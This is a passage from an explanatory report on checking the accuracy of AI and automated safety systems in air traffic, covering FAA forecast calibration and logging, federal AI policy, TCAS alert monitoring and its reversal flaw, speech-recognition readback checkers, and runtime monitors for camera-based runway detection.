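Interventions distort measured calibration most for high-probability forecasts, because managers act on the forecasts that seem most certain. Suppose SMART gives each of 100 possible overloads a 90% chance, and 90 would occur without action. If managers prevent 70 of those, only 20 happen, and the tool looks badly overconfident even though its 90% estimate was correct.

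If engineers then retrained the model on those outcomes, it could learn to predict a 20% chance of an overload in similar situations. Managers might stop acting on those situations, and the overloads would return. Engineers can avoid this only if the training data records which overloads managers tried to prevent.

Calibration is easier to check when the predicted risk is low, because managers rarely intervene. If SMART gives 1,000 sector-hours each a 2% chance of overload, about 20 overloads should follow. If 60 occur, the tool is underestimating the risk in cases its users have little reason to examine. Some of the extra overloads may come from traffic that managers moved into those sectors, so auditors would have to check each one.

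Good calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. If overloads occur in 10% of all periods, a tool that always predicts a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help managers decide when to act.

#### Logging rejected advice

When managers reject a suggestion, the traffic usually follows the original plan, so auditors can see whether the predicted overload occurs. In the invented example, auditors found the 12 overloads this way. For each suggestion, a useful log would contain the forecast, the model version, the data available at the time, each reviewer's decision and reason, and the traffic that followed.

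A log of the tool's suggestions should start with the first reviewer, because a log kept only at the local facility will omit any suggestion that FAA staff discard before it gets there. In their October letter, the House Democrats asked whether the FAA records accepted and overridden suggestions in its National Traffic Management Log or a similar system.

The log can also help evaluate the managers. They let 12 overloads happen after SMART had warned of them, perhaps because they distrusted the forecast or had no spare airspace for a reroute. The reasons in the log would help distinguish between these explanations. Managers should be able to pick a reason from a short list, so that rejecting a suggestion takes little more effort than accepting it.

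Rejected suggestions are still a biased sample, since managers chose which ones to reject. To get an unbiased sample, the FAA could randomly withhold some forecasts of minor overloads from managers and airlines. If 120 of 200 withheld forecasts came true, the estimated hit rate for minor overloads would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. The experiment would cause passengers some avoidable delays, and the FAA could not reasonably extend it to severe overloads, so the hit rate for those would remain uncertain.

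### Federal rules for the FAA's own AI

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It classifies AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact, as the lawmakers noted in their October letter. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment with independent review, train operators, and monitor the AI's performance once it is in use.

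The FAA has not said publicly whether it considers SMART high-impact. The definition covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as safety or critical infrastructure. The FAA could argue that SMART only advises and that managers' judgement is the principal basis for each decision, but that argument would be weak if the logs showed that managers accept almost every suggestion. The lawmakers asked the FAA either to document the required safeguards or to provide the written determination that M-25-21 requires when an agency decides a system isn't high-impact or waives a safeguard.

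The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), which includes the FAA, has an AI policy order dated 26 August, although its effective date is still the placeholder "JULY XX, 2026". The order covers AI that the department's staff and contractors use on its information systems, so it applies to SMART. It does not cover AI that airlines use, such as Flyways at Alaska Airlines.

The policy requires the department to develop processes for monitoring the accuracy, effectiveness, objectivity and usefulness of its AI. The chief data and AI officer must evaluate models on the same four points, and each agency's data office must ensure continuous monitoring and retire or replace AI when necessary. The policy requires an annual audit of the policy itself, but it sets no error limits, sample sizes or schedule for accuracy audits of the AI.

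The department's AI officer approves new and high-impact uses at agencies other than the FAA, but must delegate that authority for FAA uses in line with the FAA's independent legal powers. The FAA also has its own procurement authority. These exceptions do not remove the duty to monitor accuracy, so the department should still be checking SMART even if the FAA approved it alone. An agency can request a waiver from the policy for a particular use, but it must justify the request, state how long the waiver would last and set milestones for complying.

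The department must also list its AI uses in a public inventory on its website, and the FAA's data office must help keep the list up to date. The policy does not require entries to include error rates or audit results, so even a complete inventory might not show how well the FAA's tools work.

A separate data retention provision could make some audits impossible. The department automatically deletes the prompts and outputs of generative AI after seven days. An auditor who drew a sample at the end of a month would find only the last week's outputs. To cover the whole month, auditors would have to copy a sample elsewhere at least once a week.

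Official records are an exception. The department classifies records by the business function they serve, whether or not AI produced them, and keeps them for the periods that the National Archives approves. AI platforms are not approved storage, so staff must move any record to a proper recordkeeping system. The department would therefore keep a traffic plan drafted by a generative assistant if it became an official record, but an unused draft with a serious error might be deleted unless someone recognised its value within a week.

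The seven-day rule may not apply to SMART's forecasts, because the policy defines generative AI as models that produce synthetic content such as text, images or video, and the FAA describes SMART as predictive. But the FAA has not published which models SMART uses, and the lawmakers who requested the audit worry that it could "hallucinate" safety-critical information, a fault usually associated with generative AI. If SMART includes a language model that explains its forecasts to traffic managers, those explanations could be deleted after a week, leaving auditors with the forecasts but not the explanations that managers had acted on.

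## Fleet-wide monitoring of collision-avoidance alerts

Airliners carry TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which instructs pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote and uses no machine learning. But researchers have recorded its alerts since the 1990s, and those records show how people find a flaw in widely used automation and how long the repair takes.

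A TCAS unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and tracks the aircraft from the replies. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by data link, so one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

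### How researchers check the alerts

Pilots are supposed to report resolution advisories to controllers by radio. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, notes that these reports can be late, incomplete or absent. Aircraft also transmit their advisories to the ground automatically, so researchers can count alerts that pilots did not report.

EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), from the European air traffic organisation, describes how analysts turned such data into cases they could judge. They used 2009 recordings from four French and twelve British radars, covering about 3.4 million flight hours. Software found the alerts in the French data, extracted the aircraft's flight paths, and removed duplicates, incomplete tracks and military interceptions. Analysts then checked the encounters by hand, and an air traffic expert restored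 some that the filters had wrongly discarded. This left 1,268 resolution advisories.

The analysts also classified how pilots responded. Below about 13,500 feet, pilots correctly followed 55% of instructions to climb or descend, and did nothing or the opposite in 26% of cases. Above that altitude, the figures were 65% and 14%. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and avoided it by eye, which radar data can't show.

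Judging whether an alert was necessary raises the same problem as judging SMART's forecasts, because pilots who follow an instruction change the outcome. With TCAS, engineers can partly solve this by replaying the recorded flight paths through the same logic in a simulator and varying the pilot's response. In 2003, an Airbus climbing over France received an instruction to reduce its rate of climb, but its crew climbed faster and passed within 300 feet vertically of another Airbus. Chabert and Drévillon (2008), in *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1*, report that the second Airbus received no alert in simulations where the first crew responded correctly.

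In the United States, MIT Lincoln Laboratory has recorded alerts around Boston since 1994, and most pilots there failed to respond promptly and correctly, according to Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*. *TCAS Operational Performance Assessment in the U.S. National Airspace* (Olson and Olszta, 2010) describes a wider programme that the FAA set up later. The programme records every resolution advisory within range of its sensors and matches it with surveillance data. In Europe, EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Safety Bulletin No 9* combined automatic data from 13 radar stations with about 10,000 reports from more than 200 airlines. The radar data give a count of alerts, and the reports can explain what the crew saw and why they acted as they did.

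### The flaw in the reversal logic

Version 7.0 of TCAS II, which became the standard around 2000, could reverse its instructions during an encounter between two TCAS-equipped aircraft. If one pilot did not comply, "climb" could change to "descend" for one aircraft and "descend" to "climb" for the other. But the logic was designed on the assumption that each unit's own pilot would comply, and it did not allow a reversal while the two aircraft were manoeuvring vertically at the same altitude.

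Those two rules could keep both aircraft on a collision course. Suppose one crew receives an instruction to climb but descends because a controller has told them to. The other crew follows its own instruction to descend. Both aircraft lose height, and the first aircraft's unit keeps calculating that a climb would prevent a collision. Because the aircraft stay level with each other, the units never issue the reversal that could separate them.

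Analysts in a EUROCONTROL project predicted this failure in early 2000 through analysis and simulation. According to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), the project developed a first correction in 2000. In 2001, two aircraft nearly collided near Yaizu in Japan, and Chabert and Drévillon list the flaw as a contributing factor.

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. As they began descending, their TCAS instructed them to climb, but they continued down. The Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend, and they did. The two aircraft stayed level with each other as they descended, so neither unit reversed its instruction. They collided at 34,890 feet, killing everyone on board both aircraft.

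Researchers then looked for similar events. Monitoring programmes detected most of the 12 incidents known by 2006, and Zeitlin and colleagues report that every programme set up to detect such events had found some. Besides the Überlingen accident, Chabert and Drévillon describe eight events in Europe in which only chance prevented a collision.

### Estimating the risk from near misses

Collisions are too rare to count, so the analysts estimated how often the flaw appeared and multiplied that rate by the chance that it would end in a collision. At one large European airline, the flaw appeared twice in about 423,000 flight hours, or 4.7 times per million hours. With only two events, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 17 per million.

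For the second number, they used the distances at which aircraft had passed each other. In the 14 events known by 2010, the average separation was 150 feet vertically and 0.9 nautical miles (about 5,470 feet) horizontally. A near mid-air collision means passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and the analysts assumed that one in ten of those would be an actual collision:

(100 / 150) × (500 / 5,470) × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

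So about six events in 1,000 would end in a collision. The calculation treats the miss distance as random. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that another method gives collision probabilities four times lower.

The 2008 study put the risk from the reversal flaw at one collision every four years in European airspace. It added a second problem, in which pilots misunderstood the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" and moved towards the other aircraft, as the Airbus crew had done in 2003. It put the combined risk at one collision every three years, more than 25 times the tolerable rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

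The 2009 recordings contained two events of each kind, and the revised estimate fell to one collision every 7.5 years, with a 95% interval of 5 to 11 years. EUROCONTROL suggests that the estimate fell because pilots had become more aware of the problems, but also that analysts may have searched less aggressively and overlooked some events. The revised rate was still about ten times the tolerable rate. A few near misses can therefore show that a system fails such a strict limit.

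### Sixteen years to repair the fleet

The final correction made each unit monitor its own aircraft's vertical speed. If the pilot was not following an instruction, the unit no longer calculated as though they were, and could reverse the instruction sooner. The correction also relaxed the rule that blocked reversals when the aircraft were at the same altitude. A separate change replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off".

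Several organisations tested the reversal change independently, each simulating hundreds of thousands or millions of encounters. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of the encounters most likely to expose the flaw, the change cut near mid-air collisions by 46%. The reduction was only 24% at the lowest altitudes, where alerts come 15 to 20 seconds before closest approach, leaving little time to notice that a pilot isn't complying. Engineers who reviewed the proposed code by hand found a few significant logical errors that they could correct before release.

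The simulations also showed that the correction could cause collisions that version 7.0 would have prevented. But version 7.0 was safer only if pilots obeyed more than about 99% of instructions, and the monitoring data had already shown that they did not.

American and European standards committees agreed on version 7.1 in March 2008, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1*. In December 2011, the European Union required version 7.1 on new aircraft from 1 March 2012 and on existing ones by 1 December 2015. EUROCONTROL's *Version 7.1 is coming* (2012) lists ICAO's later worldwide deadlines of 2014 and 2017. The final European deadline for installing the fix therefore came almost 16 years after the prediction and more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision.

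More than seven of those years came after the committees had agreed on the new standard. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* says all aircraft needed the new version as soon as practically possible, but that industry needed a realistic time to adapt. Boeing told EASA that the reversal change was an incremental safety benefit, and opposed the "level off" change because it could cause excessive manoeuvres and extra alerts. At the 2010 estimate of one collision every 7.5 years, a European fleet that kept version 7.0 for those seven years could have expected about one collision. Any airlines that upgraded before the deadline reduced this risk.

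### False alerts near Washington in 2025

On the morning of 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport received collision alerts when no other aircraft were near them. CBS News' *Flights to Reagan National Airport in D.C. received false collision alerts* lists at least 12 crews that reported alerts between 6 and 10 a.m., including three that broke off their landings. One pilot's display showed "an unknown target descending rapidly", according to The Washington Times (2025). Muntean reported for CNN that another pilot, at about 1,200 feet, told the tower that somebody was diving straight onto the aircraft. A month earlier, an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

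The controllers could independently check the alerts by looking for the reported aircraft. One told an inbound crew that nobody had seen anything except on TCAS. The reports also came from different aircraft in the same place on the same morning, which pointed to an outside cause rather than a faulty TCAS unit.

The FAA then analysed radio signals in the area. In a letter of 14 April, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote that this analysis identified a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site as the cause. The FAA had approved the system for a particular frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring bands. The agency concluded that the Secret Service had operated the system outside those limits, and said it had received no notice that the system would be switched on.

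Other official accounts differed on who was responsible. At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz said the Navy had apparently used the same radio band as TCAS, despite an FAA warning to the Navy and the Secret Service. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's acting head confirmed his account. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

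On this evidence, the TCAS logic probably worked as designed but received false inputs. Such interference lies outside the system's operational design domain. Replaying the alerts through the logic would have shown no fault, so investigators also needed a record of the radio environment. Patterns across flights can also reveal problems unrelated to interference. FAA's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) recommends continued monitoring partly because a cluster of alerts in one place may indicate badly designed airspace.

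### ACAS X and advice from computed tables

The FAA has been developing a successor, ACAS X, since 2008. Its engineers describe how aircraft are likely to move and assign penalties to bad outcomes, rather than writing a rule for each kind of encounter. A computer then works backwards from the closest approach to find the instruction with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The results go into a table, which the onboard unit reads during flight.

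In an invented example, a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and any alert carries a penalty of 5. If the chance of a near collision is 2% without an alert and 0.1% after a "climb" instruction, the expected penalty is 20 points without an alert and 6 with the instruction, so the table selects "climb". If the chance without an alert is only 0.2%, the expected penalty is 2 points, less than the 5 for an alert, so the unit issues none. Raising the alert penalty would reduce false alarms but delay or prevent some warnings.

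The table stays fixed in service, so ACAS X does not learn from its own flights, but records of real traffic and pilot behaviour help to test it before release. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) describes tests of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, with a range of pilot responses seen in real operations. EUROCONTROL used close encounters selected from radar data and model-generated encounters that it had checked for realism. Tests built to resemble ordinary traffic probably would not include false signals like those near Washington.

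European law now allows aircraft to fly with either ACAS Xa or TCAS II. Neither the FAA nor EUROCONTROL appears to have published a monitoring plan or in-service results for ACAS Xa. Existing ground stations should be able to record many of its alerts, since it is interoperable with TCAS II and coordinates with other aircraft in the same way. But diagnosing and fixing a fault may be harder. Analysts could trace the reversal problem in TCAS II to particular rules and rewrite them, whereas in ACAS X they might have to change a penalty or the model of aircraft movement and recompute the table, which could alter the advice in encounters unrelated to the fault.

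### What machine-learning systems can borrow

The most useful practice to copy is automatic recording, which does not depend on users to report problems. The records should cover users' responses as well as the system's outputs, since the case for repairing TCAS was based partly on evidence that pilots often did not follow its alerts.

Machine-learning teams can also estimate the risk of rare accidents from more frequent near misses, and replay recorded cases through a proposed update before releasing it. As with TCAS, they should look for cases that the new version gets wrong but the old one got right. Replay works best when the system's advice did not affect the recorded inputs. If it did, engineers need a simulator that models how people and traffic would have responded.

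Thousands of aircraft from different manufacturers ran the same TCAS logic, so an event at one airline was evidence about all of those aircraft. Airlines that buy AI tools from different suppliers, or run different versions of one tool, can't combine their error counts as easily.

Engineers also can't inspect a neural network for faults the way they inspected the TCAS code. The analysts who predicted the reversal failure in 2000 could identify a dangerous encounter by reasoning from written rules. A network has no such rules, so its developers are more likely to discover a weakness through testing or from errors in service. If the network's accuracy drifts, an airline can't wait 16 years for a repair, so it needs a way to restrict the tool or switch it off in the meantime.

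## Speech recognition that checks radio readbacks

TCAS acts only when two aircraft are already close. Radio readbacks are an earlier safeguard. A controller tells a crew to descend to a certain altitude, the pilot repeats the instruction, and the controller listens for mistakes. If the pilot repeats the wrong altitude and the controller doesn't notice, the aircraft may fly to it. Several research groups and companies are developing software that compares the two transmissions and warns of a mismatch.

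Detailed results on automatic readback checking come from HAAWAII, a European project that ended in 2022. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) worked on it with partners including NATS and Isavia, the British and Icelandic air traffic services. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues estimate in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* that one or two in every hundred transmissions contain a readback error. In older studies they cite, controllers caught 90% of these errors in en-route airspace, 63% at towers and 50% in approach airspace.

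### From sound to a comparison

The software first finds where each transmission starts and ends, then turns the sound into words. Next it extracts the meaning, because a correct readback may share few words with the instruction. In an example from Helmke and colleagues, a controller tells British Airways flight 2000 to slow to 180 knots until four miles from a radio beacon, then to contact the tower on 118.700. The pilot answers "one eighty to DME four tower one eighteen seven speed bird two thousand". The software has to reduce both transmissions to the same callsign, speed, condition and frequency before it can compare them.

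Errors can occur at every step. If the software cuts a transmission short, it may lose the callsign. Noise can turn one digit into another. The software identifies callsigns by matching them to aircraft known to be nearby, but the Icelandic tests had no flight plans, and about 10% of the callsigns in use were missing from the surveillance data.

Understanding the words is harder still. Icelandic controllers sometimes tell a crew to change speed "on conversion", meaning when the aircraft switches from one way of measuring speed to another, perhaps 20 minutes later. The software ignored this condition until engineers added a rule for it. Comparing the instruction with the readback can also fail if another aircraft answers, or if the software misclassifies a pilot's question as a readback.

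### Why one wrong digit matters more than three wrong words

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate:

(substituted words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

Suppose a controller says "Speedbird one two three good morning descend flight level two four zero", which is 12 words. One transcript drops "good morning" and adds "uh", so it has three errors and a word error rate of 25%. Another ends in "two five zero", which is one error, or 8%. The first transcript preserves the instruction, but the second gives a level that is 1,000 feet too high. The second would cause a false alarm if the pilot read back 240, and would hide the pilot's mistake if the pilot read back 250.

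An instruction-level error rate is the share of instructions in which the software gets any essential part wrong, such as the callsign, action, value or condition. The first transcript has no such error, and the second has one in its only instruction.

Some errors in instructions are more serious than others. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate how serious it would be to lose each type of information, and turned the ratings into weights. In one of their examples, the software gets only the altitude wrong. Altitude carries about a third of the weight, so a weighted average still gives the output 0.68 out of 1. Chang and colleagues prefer a geometric mean, which multiplies the parts together so that one serious error pulls the whole score towards zero. With this method, the same output scores 0.02. Across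 200 outputs, the geometric mean correlated at 0.68 with controllers' ratings of how acceptable the outputs were, compared with 0.44 for a standard accuracy score.

### What HAAWAII found

Helmke and colleagues measured each step on recordings from London approach and Icelandic en-route airspace. These figures are for their rule-based software.

| Site and speaker | Word error rate | Instructions extracted correctly | Instructions extracted wrongly | Callsigns extracted correctly |
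|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, controllers | 2.8% | 93.2% | 3.6% | 97.5% |
| London, pilots | 7.1% | 79.9% | 11.5% | 95.9% |
| Iceland, controllers | 2.9% | 92.3% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Iceland, pilots | 10.4% | 71.3% | 9.7% | 88.4% |

Word error rates for controllers' speech are almost the same at both sites, but pilots' speech is harder to transcribe, especially in Iceland. Pilots abbreviate more, and their radio signals are often poor. Since a readback check needs both sides of the conversation, the less accurate transcript limits how well the check works.

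The researchers then tested readback checking on 7.7 hours of Icelandic speech from 2020, with the silences removed. The recordings contained about 2,200 conversations and 87 readback errors. A combination of hand-written rules and machine learning found 71 of the errors (82%). It also raised 145 false alarms, so about two thirds of its alerts were wrong.

The rule-based part alone raised 163 false alarms. This fell to 113 when the researchers gave it perfect human transcripts, and to 19 when they also gave it the correct meaning of each transmission. Most of the false alarms therefore came from misinterpreting the words, so better rules for extracting instructions would have helped more than a better microphone or speech recogniser.

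The 82% detection rate is uncertain because it is based on only 87 errors, which gives a 95% interval of about 72% to 89%. Verification bias may also have inflated the rate, because automatic analysis picked out possible errors before people checked them.

In *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*, Jameel and Helmke (2023) compare the 82% with a human detection rate of 40–60%. But the recordings came from en-route airspace, where the older studies found that controllers caught 90% of errors. The software could still improve safety if it caught errors that controllers missed. In the Icelandic recordings, controllers left about 19 of the 87 errors (22%) uncorrected. Helmke and colleagues don't give a separate detection rate for these uncorrected errors, although it would be the best measure of the software's value.

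Many of the errors also didn't need an alert. About half were missing readbacks, and a controller may reasonably accept a small difference in speed. Helmke and colleagues distinguish between errors "according to the book", errors worth showing to the controller, and errors the controller should raise with the pilot. Their test counted the first kind, so some of the 71 correct alerts might still have been a nuisance.

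### Why laboratory results look better

In May 2022, six Icelandic controllers acted out 76 exchanges, 51 of them with deliberate errors. The combined system again caught 82% of the errors, but only 13% of its alerts were wrong, against 67% on the real recordings. This share was lower because only 25 of the acted exchanges had correct readbacks that the system could wrongly flag. It flagged 6 of them, or 24%, compared with about 7% of the error-free conversations in the real recordings.

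Public summaries of the project give different results and don't explain why. *Highly Automated Air Traffic Controller Workstations with Artificial Intelligence Integration*, on the European Union's research website CORDIS, reports 82% detection and 67% false alarms. *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, also on CORDIS, reports more than 80% detection and less than 20% false alarms. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports more than 66% detection and less than 50% false alarms. Anyone buying such a system needs to ask what share of the test readbacks were wrong.

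Tests on artificial errors can also overstate how well a detector works on real ones. Real readback errors are scarce, so the HAAWAII team generated 129,000 artificial exchanges to train and validate its machine-learning detector. The detector caught 98% of the errors in artificial exchanges not used in training, but only 43% of those in the real recordings.

### Newer systems, accents and radio quality

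*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small classifier with a large language model to judge readbacks. In a test on 1,140 exchanges based on real Chinese traffic, it sorted 91% correctly into five classes, including correct, incorrect and incomplete readbacks. The system worked from human transcripts, and the researchers created the faulty readbacks by altering real ones. Only 48% of the exchanges were correct readbacks. The test shows that a language model can compare two clean texts well, but HAAWAII's results suggest that performance could fall sharply on live radio.

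Chang and colleagues tested language models on 1,000 artificial readbacks, 700 of which contained errors, so marking every readback as wrong would have scored 70%. Without special prompts or training, the models scored between 71% and 79%, and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, underestimated the seriousness of 46% of the readbacks. Three small models scored 93% to 95% after training on similar examples. Errors involving conditions, such as "climb after passing" a waypoint, remained harder to catch than wrong values or callsigns.

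Radio quality greatly affects transcript accuracy. According to *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on a training simulator for controllers, one family of speech models had a word error rate of 1.2% on clean simulated speech and 16.7% on real radio recordings. Accuracy also varies by site. *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech*, an earlier DLR paper, reported that speech recognition got 3.2% of commands wrong in Vienna and 0.6% in Prague.

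*Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?* (Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert, 2026) describes a model trained on more varied speech, taken from videos of people playing at air traffic control. Its word error rate on real radio was 21.1%, compared with 35.6% for an earlier model. The videos came from 17 countries, but more than 90% featured European or North American accents, so the model may do worse with speakers with other accents.

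Word error rates from different studies are hard to compare. Wüstenbecker and colleagues found that one general-purpose model had a rate of 71.5% on controllers' speech, largely because it wrote "FL280" where the reference had the equivalent "flight level two eight zero". They also left unintelligible passages out of the calculation, although 16.5% of the clips they checked contained at least one. Those passages matter for readback checking because a controller may have misheard them too.

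### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose pilots make 10,000 readbacks and 100 are wrong. The software detects 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 2% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong readbacks | Correct readbacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 278 alerts are real, or about 29%. Correct readbacks outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so even a 2% false alarm rate produces more false alerts than real ones. HAAWAII's "false alarm rate" of 67% is instead the share of alerts that were wrong, which would be 71% in this example.

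The alerts are even less useful if the controller has already noticed most of the errors. If controllers catch 90 of the 100 errors, and the software detects the other 10 at the same rate as the rest, it will find eight that the controllers missed, so only one alert in 35 is useful. If controllers catch only half the errors, 40 of the 278 alerts are useful, or one in seven. An approach unit might therefore accept a system that an en-route centre would switch off, if the approach unit's controllers miss more errors.

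If seven in ten alerts are false, controllers will probably start to dismiss alerts, including some real ones. The complacency experiments suggest that a controller who trusts the system too much may instead listen less carefully to readbacks and miss some of the 20 errors it doesn't flag. To make nine in ten alerts real at the same detection rate, the developers would have to cut false alarms to about nine in 9,900 correct readbacks, or 0.09%. They could get closer by showing only serious mismatches, such as a wrong altitude or runway, but controllers would then have to catch the rest themselves.

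False alarms do much less harm when specialists review recordings later. If each exchange takes a minute to check, they can review the 278 alerts in under five hours, instead of the 167 hours needed for all 10,000 exchanges. They would find 80 of the 100 errors without interrupting a controller. According to CORDIS, HAAWAII's software could already do this kind of offline analysis.

### What is in use

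No air traffic service appears to have announced a readback checker that alerts controllers in everyday operations. The HAAWAII team connected its prototype to live voice and radar data in the Reykjavik operations room on 29 June 2022, but the prototype's published detection rates come from recordings and exercises. *DLR--Skyguide Cooperation Analysis of Data Recordings from August 2025* (Helmke and Ohneiser, 2025) describes a two-day test of technical interfaces at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service.

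Commercial products are starting to appear. Rohde & Schwarz (2026), a German electronics company, demonstrated CERTIUM AI in May, which it developed with DLR to show information from radio calls on controllers' displays. Its *CERTIUM AI* page lists readback error detection among the system's uses, but the company named no live user and gave no accuracy figures in its launch announcement. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, another company, EML, has licensed DLR's speech technology and plans to use it first for Frankfurt's apron controllers, who direct aircraft around the parking areas.

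In the United States, Midwest Air Traffic Control Service, which runs control towers for the FAA under contract, plans to use an AI model called ZEE to search radio transcripts. AVweb's *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* says the company will use the transcripts for investigations, quality reviews and training, but gives no start date. ZEE's developer, Archer Aviation, is also working on live transcripts for pilots with Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes a flight-planning app. AVweb's *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions* reports that the feature is in initial testing on recorded calls and that the companies have released no accuracy figures.

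### Auditing the transcripts and the alerts

To audit a live system, people who know air traffic control would first transcribe a random sample of transmissions without seeing the software's transcripts. The sample needs enough calls from each site, from both pilots and controllers, and from both noisy and clear channels. It should also include transmissions that the software discarded. When Wüstenbecker and colleagues checked 200 clips that their filter had rejected as irrelevant, nine contained air traffic control speech.

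Auditors can score words, instructions and readback alerts separately. Running the software again on human transcripts, as the HAAWAII team did, shows whether the errors come from transcribing the speech or interpreting it.

Finding missed readback errors requires checking many exchanges. In the invented example, 20 errors lie among 9,722 exchanges without an alert, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one. HAAWAII researchers checked about 2,000 exchanges to find their 87 errors, and a presentation published by the SESAR Joint Undertaking says this was not enough. Air traffic services could pool real errors from several sites to build a larger test set. Artificial errors are easier to produce, but the fall in detection from 98% to 43% is a good reason not to rely on them alone.

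Controllers' corrections are a source of data that takes less work to collect. If speech software enters an altitude on the radar display and the controller changes it, the change serves as a label for that transcript. However, a controller may overlook a wrong entry, leave it because it doesn't matter, or change a correct one because the plan has changed.

Workload can also distort the count of corrections. Suppose the software makes 30 errors in 1,000 instructions during quiet hours, and controllers correct 27 of them. In busy hours it makes 50 errors in 1,000, but controllers have time to correct only 25. An auditor relying on the log would conclude that the software performs slightly better when traffic is heavy, although its error rate is two thirds higher. Auditors can measure this bias by transcribing a random sample from each period and checking how many errors the controllers corrected.

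Controllers also correct pilots over the radio, which gives auditors a ready-made list of real readback errors. The list leaves out the errors that controllers missed, which are the ones the software most needs to catch. In the Icelandic recordings, it would have omitted about one in five readback errors.

### When the airspace changes

Speech software can become less accurate when an airline starts flying to an airport, planners rename a waypoint, or a new procedure brings new phrases. Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues (2025) examined an extreme version of this problem in *DLR--Skyguide Cooperation Speech Understanding Results for Skyguide Voice Recordings*. They tested models developed for Vienna on more than 4,000 transmissions from Zurich, paying particular attention to new speakers, waypoints and airline names. An air traffic service could run a similar but smaller test before each airspace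 change, using recordings of controllers and pilots saying the new names.

Between audits, the service can track the share of words that the software doesn't use when it extracts instructions. In the HAAWAII tests, this share was about 10% for London controllers and 19% for Icelandic pilots. A sudden rise at one site could mean that people there have begun using a phrase the software doesn't know, as with "on conversion".

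Another automatic check compares each transcript with the instructions that would make sense in the current traffic. *Speech recognition technology for air traffic controllers* (2018) describes an earlier DLR project in which software predicted likely commands and treated any other command as a recognition error. This catches many misheard digits, but it could also reject correct transcripts when a procedure has changed and the predictions are out of date, or when a controller gives an unusual instruction in an emergency.

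A new microphone or radio can change how the same words sound. If the service replaces the headsets at one controller's desk, a separate control chart for that desk would help reveal any jump in errors, and a record of equipment changes would help engineers find the cause.

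## Runtime monitors for cameras that detect runways and aircraft

A pilot or autopilot acts on an airborne camera system's output within seconds, whereas auditors can check a radio transcript the next day. At 145 knots, an airliner covers the last three nautical miles before the runway in about 75 seconds. A system that analyses ten images a second would locate the runway about 750 times in that time, too many for anyone to review before the pilot or autopilot acts on them.

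Testing before approval does not remove the problem. Engineers normally check how much of a program's code their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that almost any image exercises every neuron in a neural network, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks inputs or outputs while the system is running. If the monitor rejects an image, the system discards its answer and the pilot relies on the view outside or on other instruments.

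*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these monitors by whether they examine the operating conditions, the image, or the model's behaviour. The team, from French research institutes and the electronics company Thales, built one monitor of each type and tested all three on runway detection.

### Checking the operating conditions

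The first monitor checks whether the flight is within the system's operational design domain. For the runway detector, that means clear daylight, a fully visible runway with standard markings, and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped approach path to exactly one runway.

The monitor takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its attitude from motion sensors. It calculates the distance to the runway and the vertical and sideways angles of the approach. It compares these three values, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, with fixed limits. For example, the distance must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the roll no more than 10 degrees either way. If any of the six values is outside its limits, the monitor rejects the image before the model processes it.

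Engineers can verify such simple rules much as they verify ordinary software. But the monitor can't detect model errors that occur within the limits, and it can only check conditions it has data on. In the experiment it had no weather data, so it would have accepted an image full of fog.

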